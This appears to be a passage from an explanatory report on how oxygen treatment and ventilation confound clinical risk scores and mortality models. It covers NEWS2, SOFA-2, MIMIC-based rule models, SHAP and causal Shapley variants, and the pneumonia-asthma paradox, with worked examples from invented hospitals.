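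Some staff may nevertheless have treated patients with the aim of lowering the score. In certain patients, mostly those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, too much oxygen leads to a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide, so doctors aim for a saturation of only 88 to 92%. Under the 2012 rules, such a patient could score 5 while within this range, with 3 points for low saturation and 2 for receiving oxygen. Users warned the College that this might encourage staff to give more oxygen to bring the score down, which would be harmful even though the score was a valid measure of risk.

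NEWS2 therefore has a second saturation scale for patients with this condition. On the College's scoring chart, a saturation of 88 to 92% scores 0, as does any higher saturation in a patient breathing air. For a patient on oxygen, 93 to 94% scores 1, 95 to 96% scores 2, and 97% or more scores 3. Oxygen itself adds 2 points, so a saturation of 97% scores a total of 5 on oxygen and 0 on air.

The oxygen item in NEWS2 has only two settings, air and oxygen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine warned in *NEWS2 and oxygen requirement* (2020) that a patient's need for oxygen could rise rapidly without adding a point to the score. The College advised hospitals to treat a rapid rise as a reason to escalate care, even if the score did not change.

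The revised SOFA score for intensive care, SOFA-2, also uses the amount of oxygen given. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, developed and tested it on 3.34 million patients in nine countries. Its respiratory part gives 1 point for a P/F ratio of 300 or less, 2 points for 225 or less, 3 for 150 or less and 4 for 75 or less. If there is no blood gas and the saturation is below 98%, the scorer may divide saturation by FiO2 instead, with cut-offs of 300, 250, 200 and 120. The 98% limit makes sense because haemoglobin is nearly full at that level, so more oxygen can hardly raise the saturation.

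But 3 or 4 points also require *advanced ventilatory support*, which covers high-flow oxygen through the nose, mask ventilation and invasive ventilation. A patient with a P/F ratio of 140 scores 3 on high-flow oxygen and 2 on an ordinary mask, so the score partly reflects the clinicians' choice of treatment. Ranzani and colleagues use the ratio alone where a hospital has no such equipment or where doctors have agreed not to escalate treatment. Without this exception, patients in poorer hospitals would appear less ill because they had received less care.

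The table applies both sets of rules to four patients with the same saturation of 95%. None of them has a blood gas result or needs the second NEWS2 scale.

| Breathing | Saturation ÷ FiO2 | NEWS2 points for saturation and oxygen | SOFA-2 respiratory points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air | 452 | 1 | 0 |
| 24% oxygen, ordinary mask | 396 | 3 | 0 |
| 60% oxygen, ordinary mask | 158 | 3 | 2 |
| 60% oxygen, high-flow | 158 | 3 | 3 |

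Both scores separate patients whom saturation alone would leave together, but they do so partly by recording treatment.

SOFA-2 generally gives 0 points to an organ system with no measurement on the first day, on the assumption that it is normal. With this rule, 9.5% of the roughly one million patients with a total score died in intensive care. Among the 116,481 patients with every measurement on record, 19.3% died. Ranzani and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because staff collect more complete data on the sickest patients. After the first day, SOFA-2 replaces a missing value with the last recorded one, because the lack of a new measurement suggests that the patient is stable.

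### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

A P/F ratio requires blood from an artery. Clinicians draw it with a needle, which is painful, or from an arterial line, which many ventilated patients already have. They may never take a sample from someone who is breathing comfortably. Statisticians call this *informative missingness*, because whether a value is missing is related to how ill the patient is.

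Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) found in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* that such gaps can affect a mortality model. They used 24,508 cases from MIMIC-II, which covers 2001 to 2008, and 17 variables found in common severity scores. These included age, the coma score, blood pressure and the P/F ratio, but not intubation. For measurements that varied over time, they used the worst value from the first 24 hours.

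The team first trained many decision trees and turned each path through a tree into a rule. A rule might pick out patients over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10. A regression then shrank the weights of unhelpful rules to zero, leaving 126 of about 2,000 rules. On patients held back from training, the model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for deaths and for survivors) of 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest, the best method in earlier work on these data.

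Fifteen hospital and intensive care clinicians then judged the rules. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges for the patients it covered beside those for the whole sample. They rated the change in the risk of death on a five-point scale, from a large decrease to a large increase, without seeing how many patients had died. The task took each clinician about 41 minutes, whereas reviewing 24,508 cases one by one would have been impossible.

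Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules twice, by observed mortality and by the clinicians' average answer, and subtracted one rank from the other:

> rank difference = rank by observed mortality − rank by judged risk

A large negative difference means the clinicians thought the patients were in more danger than the data indicated, and a large positive one means the reverse. (The paper's methods section subtracts in the opposite order, but its results table follows this one.) The clinicians judged risk well overall. When the team sorted the rules into five groups by judged risk, observed mortality rose from each group to the next. The team then examined the twelve rules with the most extreme differences, six in each direction.

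Two of the twelve rules applied to patients with high P/F ratios, above about 342 in one rule and 337 in the other. The clinicians rated these patients as low risk, since a high ratio normally means healthy lungs, but mortality was higher than they expected.

The cause was the way missing values had been filled in. In MIMIC-II, 54% of patients had no P/F ratio and were assigned the mean of the recorded values, 332.6, which fell just below the cut-off in both rules. Of the patients with a missing ratio, 94.2% were not intubated, while 60.35% of those with a recorded ratio were. A rule that required a ratio above 337 therefore excluded every patient with a missing value, almost all of whom had no breathing tube. The patients it selected all had a real blood gas result and most were intubated, so the rule largely reflected intubation rather than good lung function.

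The death rates support this explanation. Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, 4.6% of those who were not intubated died, which agrees with the clinicians' judgement. Among intubated patients above the same cut-off, 13% died. About 60% of the patients above the cut-off were intubated, so the combined rate was near 10%. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with pointing out that replacing missing values of this ratio with the mean can produce wrong risk estimates near the mean.

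The team tested whether a model could infer intubation status from the other variables in MIMIC-III, the successor database. Its predictions were 97% accurate. The paper's other figures imply that about three in ten patients were intubated, so predicting "not intubated" for every patient would have been only about 70% accurate. Deleting ventilator status from a dataset like this one would therefore remove very little information about ventilation.

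Such high accuracy also suggests poor overlap between intubated patients and the rest, but it is an imperfect test of overlap because the variables cover a whole day, which for many patients must have included time on the ventilator. The 97% accuracy probably reflects both the effect of ventilation on the measurements and the condition that led to intubation.

The P/F ratio was the most important variable in both a model of mortality and a model of the clinicians' answers, but for different reasons. The clinicians were responding to what the ratio indicates about the lungs, while in the mortality model it was largely a proxy for intubation. Comparing only the two rankings would therefore have wrongly suggested that the mortality model and the clinicians agreed.

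### A coma score that recorded the tube

Another of the twelve rules covered patients with very low coma scores but fairly good P/F ratios and kidney function. The clinicians expected many of them to die, but fewer did. The problem here was miscoding in MIMIC-II, which gave intubated patients, who cannot speak, the lowest possible coma score. The team that maintains the database confirmed this.

Of the 1,236 patients who had a coma score below 8 and were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. Counting all of these patients as deeply comatose gives a death rate of about 20%, which makes deep coma look less dangerous than it is. The P/F ratio had the opposite error, because intubation made a good ratio look too dangerous. An analyst who knew only that intubation was a hidden factor in the data could not have predicted the direction of either error.

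SOFA-2 has a rule for a closely related problem, scoring consciousness in sedated patients. The scorer uses the last coma score recorded before sedation, or gives 0 points if there is none. This avoids labelling every sedated patient as comatose, but a patient who was unconscious before sedation and has no earlier score will appear to have normal brain function.

When clinicians and data disagree, the clinicians are sometimes wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 when the patient's other measurements were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin in the blood, both of which other research has linked to death. Gennatas and colleagues also list three rules in which the clinicians overestimated the risk of patients with a low heart rate and a reduced coma score. The clinicians may have misjudged these patients, but the miscoded coma scores could equally have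 caused the disagreement.

### What happened when the disputed rules were removed

The team next tested whether a model would improve without the rules for which clinicians' assessments differed most from the data. They trained models on 70% of MIMIC-II and tested them on three sets of patients: the remaining 30%, the MIMIC-II patients as recorded in MIMIC-III with many values regenerated from the raw data, and new patients treated at the same hospital between 2008 and 2012.

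Removing disputed rules made predictions worse on the held-back 30% but better on both MIMIC-III sets. Performance fell again when the team kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, presumably because the model had become too simple. Models limited to the less disputed rules needed only about 400 training patients to reach their best performance, compared with about 800 for models with all the rules. The advantage disappeared when the team both trained and tested on MIMIC-III.

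A less drastic version of the method keeps every rule but makes disputed ones more expensive to use. In its simplest form, the penalty on each rule is:

> penalty = λ × (size of rank difference ÷ spread of clinicians' answers) × size of the rule's weight

A rule loses more weight when the clinicians disagree with the data and less when they disagree among themselves. λ sets how much to trust the clinicians, and at 0 their answers have no effect. Gennatas and colleagues point out that λ must be chosen on independent data. A random sample from the original database contains the same misleading correlations, so with enough patients, tuning on that sample will set λ to 0.

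This is good evidence that a model can score better on an ordinary held-out test by using treatment markers, but weaker evidence that removing confounding caused the improvement. One of the two later test sets consisted of the same patients with corrected or altered values, so dropping a rule that depended on the old coding would have helped whether or not intubation was involved. All the data came from one hospital, and all the clinicians came from one university. The filter also penalizes any rule the clinicians misjudge, such as those for urea and bilirubin.

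### Oxygen in two models from 2026

Newer databases record oxygen treatment in more detail, and it often ranks near the top of a model's explanation. Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden (2026), in *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage*, used information recorded in the first hour to predict death among 10,000 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 12.1% died in hospital. One version of the model had laboratory results and other hospital data, while another had only what staff might know at the scene of a mass-casualty incident. The best model type with the full data had an area under the curve of 0.809, and the same type reached 0.750 with the limited data.

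In both versions, supplemental oxygen, saturation, breathing rate and level of consciousness were among the largest SHAP contributors. Solaiman and colleagues describe the limited version as "vitals-only" and take the stability of their results as a sign of underlying physiological relevance. But that version's inputs include whether the patient is on oxygen, which depends on a decision by staff as well as on physiology. Restricting data to the first hour excludes later treatment, but not oxygen that a paramedic or nurse started within minutes.

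The study did not test for confounding, and it says that its SHAP results are not standalone evidence of causes. It also retrained the models with one vital sign removed at a time, but the results hardly help to rank the signs, because the area under the curve fell from 0.750 to between 0.586 and 0.599 whichever sign was removed. Breathing rate alone gave 0.602, better than any set of four. One possible explanation is that the reduced sets also lacked the oxygen and consciousness variables, in which case those variables, not the vital signs, accounted for much of the models' earlier performance. In a separate analysis of admission to intensive care within 24 hours, removing saturation reduced performance less than removing any other sign.

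In a well-equipped emergency department, a patient without an oxygen mask usually does not need one. At the scene of a disaster, where the model is proposed for use, a patient may have no mask because the oxygen has run out. A model trained on hospital data could then underestimate that patient's risk.

*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (Bogdan, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with and without a treatment marker. The study included 108 patients in one intensive care unit, 71 of whom died there. The marker was the highest level of breathing support in the first 72 hours, from ordinary oxygen to invasive ventilation. Of the 74 patients who needed invasive ventilation, 70 died, compared with one of the other 34, which gives an unadjusted odds ratio of about 578.

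Breathing support dominated the SHAP values when the model included it. Without it, the leading variables were the oxygen pressure (PaO2) at admission, an enzyme released by damaged tissue, the change in PaO2 over 72 hours, blood acidity and oxygen saturation at admission. Bogdan and colleagues treat the version without breathing support as their main analysis, because support over three days is not known at admission and may reflect decisions to escalate or stop treatment. That was a sensible choice, and their main models still predicted fairly well, with areas under the curve from 0.822 at admission to 0.895 at 72 hours.

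They see this as a possible physiological signal beyond the intensity of support. There may well be one, but the new ranking cannot establish it, because when two variables carry similar information and one is removed, a model usually relies more on the other. PaO2 and saturation already ranked just behind breathing support in the first version. The records also lacked FiO2, so a PaO2 of 60 could belong to a patient on room air or to one on nearly pure oxygen. A rise in PaO2 over three days could mean that the lungs had recovered or that someone had turned up the ventilator.

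Here too, whether a patient had a blood gas result was related to survival. At 72 hours, 70.4% of the patients who eventually died had a result, compared with 43.2% of the survivors, some of whom had probably moved to an ordinary ward. The models replaced missing results with the median, much as the MIMIC-II models had used the mean. Adding a variable for whether a 72-hour result existed raised the area under the curve only from 0.895 to 0.907, so the missing values may have had little effect on accuracy. It is hard to be sure with so few patients, because a stable model with this many variables would have needed about 1,200 by the study's estimate.

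## What do SHAP values and readable models report when the data are confounded?

Most of the clinical models discussed so far come with a SHAP ranking. SHAP divides a model's prediction among its input features. If the model has learned a confounded association, the SHAP values can divide the prediction correctly and still reflect the confounding.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals the patient's inputs one at a time, noting how far the expected prediction moves with each. The size of each move depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. The share of input *i*, its SHAP value, is:

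> φ(i) = sum over all S of w(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)]
>
> w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The weight w(S) is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*. The shares always add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction.

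When a model has only one input, there is only one order in which to add inputs. In the first invented hospital, ventilation lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% in severely ill patients and from 5% to 4% in mildly ill ones. A model with ventilation as its only input predicts a 31% risk for every ventilated patient and 9.5% for everyone else. Its average prediction is 15.6%.

> SHAP value on a ventilator: 31.0 − 15.6 = +15.4 points
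>
> SHAP value off a ventilator: 9.5 − 15.6 = −6.1 points

Both values describe the model accurately, and ventilated patients at this hospital do die more often. But neither value reflects that another 310 of them would have died without a ventilator.

SHAP values also depend on the patients used to calculate the average prediction. Suppose an analyst explains the same model using patients from an intensive care unit where three quarters are on ventilators. The average prediction is now 25.6%, and the SHAP values for ventilation become +5.4 for ventilated patients and −16.1 for the others, although neither the model nor the effect of ventilation has changed.

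### Two ways to leave an input out

When a model has several inputs, the analyst must decide what it means not to know one of them. *Conditional averaging* takes the mean prediction over patients who match this patient on the known inputs. *Interventional averaging*, also called marginal averaging, holds the known inputs at the patient's values and fills in the others from patients picked at random, whether or not the combination is plausible. If f is the model, x the patient's values and E an average over patients, then:

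> conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) given that X matches x on S ]
>
> interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x on S, random values elsewhere) ]

The choice can reverse the sign of the answer. Suppose the invented hospital records severity perfectly and the model uses both severity and ventilation. For a severely ill patient on a ventilator, the model correctly predicts 40%. The table gives the expected prediction at each stage.

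| Known about the patient | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| On a ventilator | 31.0% | 14.3% |
| Severely ill | 42.5% | 47.1% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

With interventional averaging, revealing that a patient is on a ventilator lowers the expected prediction, whether the analyst reveals it first (15.6% to 14.3%) or second (47.1% to 40.0%), and ventilation's SHAP value is about −4.3 points. With conditional averaging, the same information raises the expected prediction by 15.4 points when revealed first and lowers it by 2.5 points when revealed second, so the SHAP value is +6.4 points. Conditional averaging makes ventilation look harmful because being on a ventilator is evidence of severe illness. This happens even though there is no hidden confounding and the model's predictions are correct for every patient.

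Conditional averaging can even credit an input that the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) prove this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, using a model that copies one of two inputs that always have the same value. A hospital example would be a ventilator-care checklist that nurses complete for every ventilated patient and for nobody else. If a model has access to both ventilator status and the checklist but uses only ventilator status, conditional averaging gives each of them +7.7 points, because either one is enough to work out the prediction. Interventional averaging gives ventilator status the full +15.4 points and the checklist zero.

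Janzing and colleagues therefore recommend interventional averaging to find out what an algorithm relies on. They distinguish a patient's true characteristics from the values entered into the computer, and the intervention changes only the entered values. For example, it can change the ventilator entry from "no" to "yes" without anyone intubating the patient. The argument so requires no assumptions about causes outside the computer and supports no conclusions about them.

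Interventional averaging runs the model on patients who could not exist, such as one with ventilator pressure settings but no ventilator. *Causal SHAP* (2025) lists such impossible combinations among the drawbacks of treating inputs as independent. The training data contain no patients like these, so a flexible model's predictions for them may be close to arbitrary, but those predictions still enter the SHAP values.

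Interventional averaging gave ventilation's SHAP value the right sign in the example only because the severity record was perfect. If the record is wrong for one patient in five, as in the earlier table, the best model predicts 37.2% for a ventilated patient recorded as severe, and ventilation's SHAP value becomes +11.8 points. The averaging is unchanged, but the model now uses ventilator status to compensate for errors in the severity record, and SHAP correctly attributes part of the prediction to ventilator status.

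### Why a readable model does not help

A reader can see how a glass-box model reaches a prediction, which removes one source of doubt. When the prediction is just the sum of one risk curve per variable, a variable's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height. The SHAP values therefore contain the same information as the curves, including the same confounding.

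Weng and colleagues' sepsis model from Huzhou, for example, is an ordinary logistic regression presented as a nomogram, a printed chart on which a doctor adds up points. The odds ratio for ventilation was 8.78 before adjustment and 6.97 after it. Their worked example is a hypothetical 70-year-old on a ventilator and vasopressors, whose estimated risk of death is 50%. With an odds ratio of 6.97, changing only the ventilator entry to "no" would lower that estimate to about 13%. A doctor can check this arithmetic by hand, but following it as advice would mean disconnecting the patient from the ventilator.

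Good test results don't rule out confounding either, because they measure how well a model predicts, and a confounded input can predict very well. In the kidney disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues, insulin prescription ranked first by SHAP value only because diabetes was missing from the inputs. Yet the predicted risks agreed well with how often the disease occurred in 100,000 new simulated patients. These patients came from the same simulated process as the training data, so insulin predicted disease as well among them as in training.

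A fully transparent model would have had the same problem. Carriero and colleagues connect it to the Table 2 fallacy. They also doubt that models divide neatly into glass boxes and black boxes, because a logistic regression with hundreds of interacting terms may be harder to follow than a small, constrained neural network.

### Published rankings led by treatment

Treatments often appear near the top of published explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a systematic review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. The predictors these studies commonly highlighted included vasopressor exposure.

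Part of the reason lies in how researchers build the rankings. They usually average the size of each input's SHAP values over all patients, ignoring the sign. For a yes-or-no input in an additive model, this average works out as:

> mean size of SHAP value = 2 × p × (1 − p) × d

where *p* is the proportion of patients with a "yes" and *d* is how far a "yes" moves the prediction. The result is largest when half the patients have had the treatment. In the Huzhou training data, 48% of patients were ventilated, while 2% received ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Had the model included ECMO, that treatment would have needed about twelve times ventilation's influence on a prediction to rank equally. A high rank for ventilation therefore reflects how common it is as well as how strongly it goes with death.

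Weng and colleagues describe their finding in incompatible ways. They call ventilation and vasopressors independent risk factors and expect SHAP to give insight into "potential intervention thresholds". But they also cite research in which patients who received ventilation or a vasopressor early did better, which is hard to reconcile with either treatment being a cause of death. They limit vital signs, laboratory results and severity scores to the 24 hours after sepsis began but state no such limit for treatments, so some patients may have gone onto the ventilator days later, as they were dying.

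In the Bogotá cancer study, Nieto and colleagues use more confident causal language, writing that SHAP demonstrated that acute physiology and organ dysfunction "primarily drove short-term outcomes", more than the cancer diagnosis did. Yet the four leading predictors of death in the unit included ventilatory support, vasopressors and methylene blue, a drug doctors can use to raise blood pressure in severe shock. That ranking came from the model's built-in importance measure, and the separate SHAP analysis also emphasised organ support. The conclusion is plausible, because doctors give these treatments to patients whose organs are failing. But it depends on reading each treatment as a marker of the underlying illness, and the ranking cannot distinguish the illness from the treatment or from local prescribing habits.

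*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, the neurological study that ranked ventilation second after the coma score, is much more careful. It uses only treatments from the first 24 hours and states that they are not "causal determinants of mortality". It describes ventilation and vasopressors as markers of both illness severity and clinicians' decisions, which vary with local practice. It also advises against adding the SHAP value of the SOFA score to those of its components, because they overlap. But one sentence in the discussion suggests that SHAP may help clinicians judge "whether any component is modifiable", which brings back the causal reading.

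That study also shows the limits of external validation. Its model, trained on 5,474 patients in MIMIC-IV, had an area under the curve of 0.841 in 1,368 other MIMIC-IV patients and 0.801 in 5,236 patients from a database of hospitals across the United States. The study's counts give unadjusted odds ratios for ventilation of about 4.1 in MIMIC-IV as a whole and 5.0 in the second database. We would expect the two databases to agree like this if doctors everywhere intubate the patients who look worst. The agreement supports using the model to predict, but it doesn't make it any more likely that ventilators cause the deaths.

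A paper can word its explanations carefully in a sentence or two. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients taking a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, notes that its most influential predictors may be markers of disease severity or of complicated treatment. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* observes that readers often take important features for causes of disease and that authors may describe them that way without noticing, though it does not count how often either happens.

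Two surveys have counted how often prediction studies interpret predictors as causes, although neither is specific to SHAP. *Prediction or causality?* (Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. Of the 47 studies that aimed to predict, 14 (30%) interpreted their predictors as causes, often by suggesting that doctors change the modifiable ones. The paper gives an example similar to the ventilator case. If a model associates taking a medicine with death, patients should not conclude that stopping it would lengthen their lives. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 cohort studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis. Of the 30 that had a predictive question or used predictive methods, 15 interpreted predictors as causes and 19 proposed interventions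 to change them.

The gap between 30% and 50% may reflect the choice of journals as much as any trend, since Ramspek and colleagues sampled highly ranked ones and found no confusion in 30 articles from general medicine. Neither figure measures how often SHAP papers make the mistake. A chart in which red dots "increase risk" could make it more likely, but that is a guess. Ramspek and colleagues also cite a poll at a transfusion conference, where 40% of 435 people thought that stepwise selection, which adds and drops variables by their statistical significance, was a valid way to adjust for confounding. Stepwise selection was the last step in building the Huzhou model.

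### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the SHAP calculation. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. Ordinary interventional SHAP attributes both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December, and season influences temperature, so one might want season to receive some of the credit even if the model barely uses it.

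*Causal Shapley values* do this by changing how the absent inputs are treated. When the analyst fixes one input, the inputs it causes change accordingly, while its own causes stay as they were. For example, fixing the season changes the temperature, but not the reverse. The analyst must supply a causal order, which may be partial, and must say whether inputs with no order between them are correlated because they share a hidden cause or because they influence each other.

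*Asymmetric Shapley values* require only the causal order of the inputs. They use conditional averaging but count only sequences in which causes come before their effects, which gives root causes more of the credit. Heskes and colleagues object that these values cannot distinguish a shared hidden cause from mutual influence. The values can also change sharply when an analyst declares an order between two inputs that have no real link. In one example, the two inputs' shares change from a quarter each to zero and a half, although the model and data stay the same.

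*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) addresses collider bias. In its example, a model predicts diabetes from a blood glucose reading and the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose. If the reading is high, a large breakfast could explain it and makes diabetes less likely, so ordinary Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. The paper's method treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by intervention, which removes the false association and correctly gives carbohydrates a value of zero.

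Calculating cc-Shapley values requires a causal graph of all the inputs and the outcome, and the assumption that no confounder is missing from it. The values generally do not add up to the prediction. They also include the plain association between each input and the outcome as a term, so a symptom can count as informative about the disease that causes it. For ventilation, that term is the confounded +15.4 points.

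The next table shows ventilation's value, in percentage points, under each of these versions for the severely ill, ventilated patient in the invented hospital. It covers two cases, one where the severity record is perfect and one where it is wrong for one patient in five. The causal versions use a graph in which recorded severity affects ventilation and both affect death.

| Version | Perfect severity record | One in five wrong |
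|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, interventional | −4.3 | +11.8 |
| Ordinary, conditional | +6.4 | +12.3 |
| Asymmetric | −2.5 | +9.2 |
| Causal | −1.9 | +9.8 |
| cc-Shapley | +6.4 | +12.3 |

None of the negative values equals the true benefit for this patient, which is 10 points. A Shapley value measures how much the prediction changes when we learn whether she is on a ventilator, but her doctor would want to compare her risk on a ventilator with her risk off it.

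With the faulty record, every version makes ventilation look harmful. The causal graph behind the second column is also wrong, because true severity affects both the record and the decision to ventilate. Correcting the graph doesn't help, because it changes only how the inputs vary with one another, and the confounding is in the prediction model, which stays the same. If an analyst declares a hidden common cause, setting recorded severity no longer changes ventilation, and setting ventilation doesn't change recorded severity. The causal value then equals the ordinary interventional SHAP value of +11.8 points. If severity is missing altogether and ventilation is the only input, all five versions give +15.4 points.

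Martin and Haufe also discuss do-Shapley, a version that replaces the model's prediction with the outcome itself. With ventilation as the only input, its value for a ventilated patient would be 14.3 − 15.6, or about −1.4 points, which at least has the right sign. But 14.3% would be the death rate if the hospital ventilated everybody, and an analyst cannot calculate it without severity data. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that some causal questions cannot be answered from observational data even when the whole causal structure is known.

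Researchers also rarely have a causal graph for a clinical model with many variables, as Carriero and colleagues point out. *Causal SHAP* proposes to learn the graph from the data, but an algorithm that searches for arrows among recorded variables cannot include the doctor's unrecorded alarm, and may well draw an arrow straight from the ventilator to death. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) instead aims to identify which of the measured variables act as confounders.

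These methods correct some errors. In the kidney simulation, causal or asymmetric SHAP could shift some of the credit that ordinary SHAP gave to high blood pressure back to smoking, since smoking comes first. It could not correct the result for insulin without a record of diabetes. The misleading result for age would probably remain too, because it came from restricting the data to people in hospital, and hospital admission was not an input that anyone could vary.

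### The case for ordinary SHAP

Much of this criticism does not apply when the goal is to learn what a model relies on. Interventional SHAP needs no causal graph, assigns zero to an input the model ignores, and accounts for the whole prediction. Carriero and colleagues warn firmly against causal readings but still regard such methods as good descriptive tools, with uses that include auditing and generating hypotheses. They caution that a summary simple enough to follow can hide strong interactions between inputs. They also note that the odd result for age in their simulation is a real pattern among hospital patients, and that a model meant for similar patients may benefit from using it.

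An accurate description of what a model relies on is also the quickest way to find a treatment marker. An analyst who sees insulin at the top of a ranking for kidney disease can ask which illness the prescription indicates, and whether the hospital records that illness elsewhere. In the neurological study, the model relies heavily on ventilation and vasopressors, so it may be less accurate at hospitals that use these treatments differently. If a hospital intubates earlier than those in the training data, its ventilated patients will be less ill on average, and the model will probably overestimate their risk.

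## Why can a dangerous condition appear to protect patients?

A ventilator can look dangerous because doctors use it on patients who are already likely to die. Good treatment can also produce the opposite error. If doctors treat everyone with a certain condition quickly and well, they save many patients who would otherwise have died, and the condition looks safe in the records.

Suppose that, without intensive treatment, 15% of a hospital's pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of its other pneumonia patients. For each group:

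> observed risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × share of deaths prevented)

The hospital gives intensive treatment to 20% of the patients without asthma. The table varies how well the treatment works and how many asthma patients receive it.

| Deaths prevented by treatment | Asthma patients treated | Died, asthma | Died, others | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 13.7% | 9.4% | 1.45 |
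| 30% | 90% | 11.0% | 9.4% | 1.16 |
| 60% | 30% | 12.3% | 8.8% | 1.40 |
| 60% | 90% | 6.9% | 8.8% | 0.78 |

Asthma looks protective only in the last row, where the treatment works well and doctors give it to nearly all the asthma patients. Even there, it looks protective only because asthma is moderately dangerous, and it would still have looked harmful if it had doubled the untreated risk. In the first invented hospital, severe illness raised the untreated risk tenfold and a quarter of the severely ill patients had no ventilator, so even a perfect treatment could not have made severe illness look safe.

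A treatment that prevents 60% of deaths looks dangerous only if the patients who receive it would, without it, have died at more than 2.5 times the rate of untreated patients. Ventilation in the first invented hospital prevented only 20% of deaths, so a ratio above 1.25 was enough to make it look dangerous, and the actual ratio was about 4. The more closely treatment follows severity, the worse the treatment looks and the safer the illness looks, while a more effective treatment makes both look safer.

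Chan and Wong (2022), in *Accounting for Treatment During the Development or Validation of Prediction Models*, likewise say that the underestimate of untreated risk depends on how well treatment works and how many patients receive it. They also describe a "treatment paradox" that can arise when a hospital uses a model. Doctors treat the patients with high predicted risk, more of those patients survive, and a new model fitted to the later records may associate the same warning sign with low risk.

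Both distortions may be present in a single regression. In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten (2026) analysed American hospital stays of people with Alzheimer's disease, 4.7% of which ended in death. Palliative care had an adjusted odds ratio for death of 6.19, which they rightly attribute to doctors recognising that the patient was dying. Difficulty swallowing, which can lead to choking and pneumonia, had an odds ratio of 0.57. Alkam and colleagues suggest that early intervention or careful feeding may explain this, but they did not test it. Another possibility is that patients who died soon after arrival never had their swallowing assessed.

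### The pneumonia project

The best-known case of apparent protection comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s. The project aimed to lower the cost of care by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). Hospital care for pneumonia cost 18 to 28 times as much as care outside hospital.

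Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Because the aim was to find patients who could stay at home, their main measure was the death rate among patients predicted to survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% died. All eight methods were within one percentage point of each other on this measure.

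One of the methods produced readable rules, such as one that predicted death for any patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that another rule predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma, although the doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. The paper attributes the lower risk to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

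The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one of its datasets, a network had an area under the curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what similar patterns a network might contain, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. It also gave asthma a negative coefficient, but they could see and change it.

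Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a glass-box model to the same 14,199 patients. The model adds up one risk curve per variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original team had not noticed. Anyone with medical knowledge could spot the problem by reading the risk curves. But if the model had shown asthma raising the risk by too little, probably nobody would have questioned it.

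Sending these patients home would have been unsafe because every patient in the data had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues say they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails if the risk is low because of hospital treatment. In the last row of the table above, a model would predict a 6.9% risk of death for asthma patients and 8.8% for the others, so its predictions would favour sending the asthma patients home first, even though 15% of them would die without intensive treatment.

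The same prediction can be right for another purpose. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the lower prediction for asthma patients, because it describes what happens to them under the care they receive.

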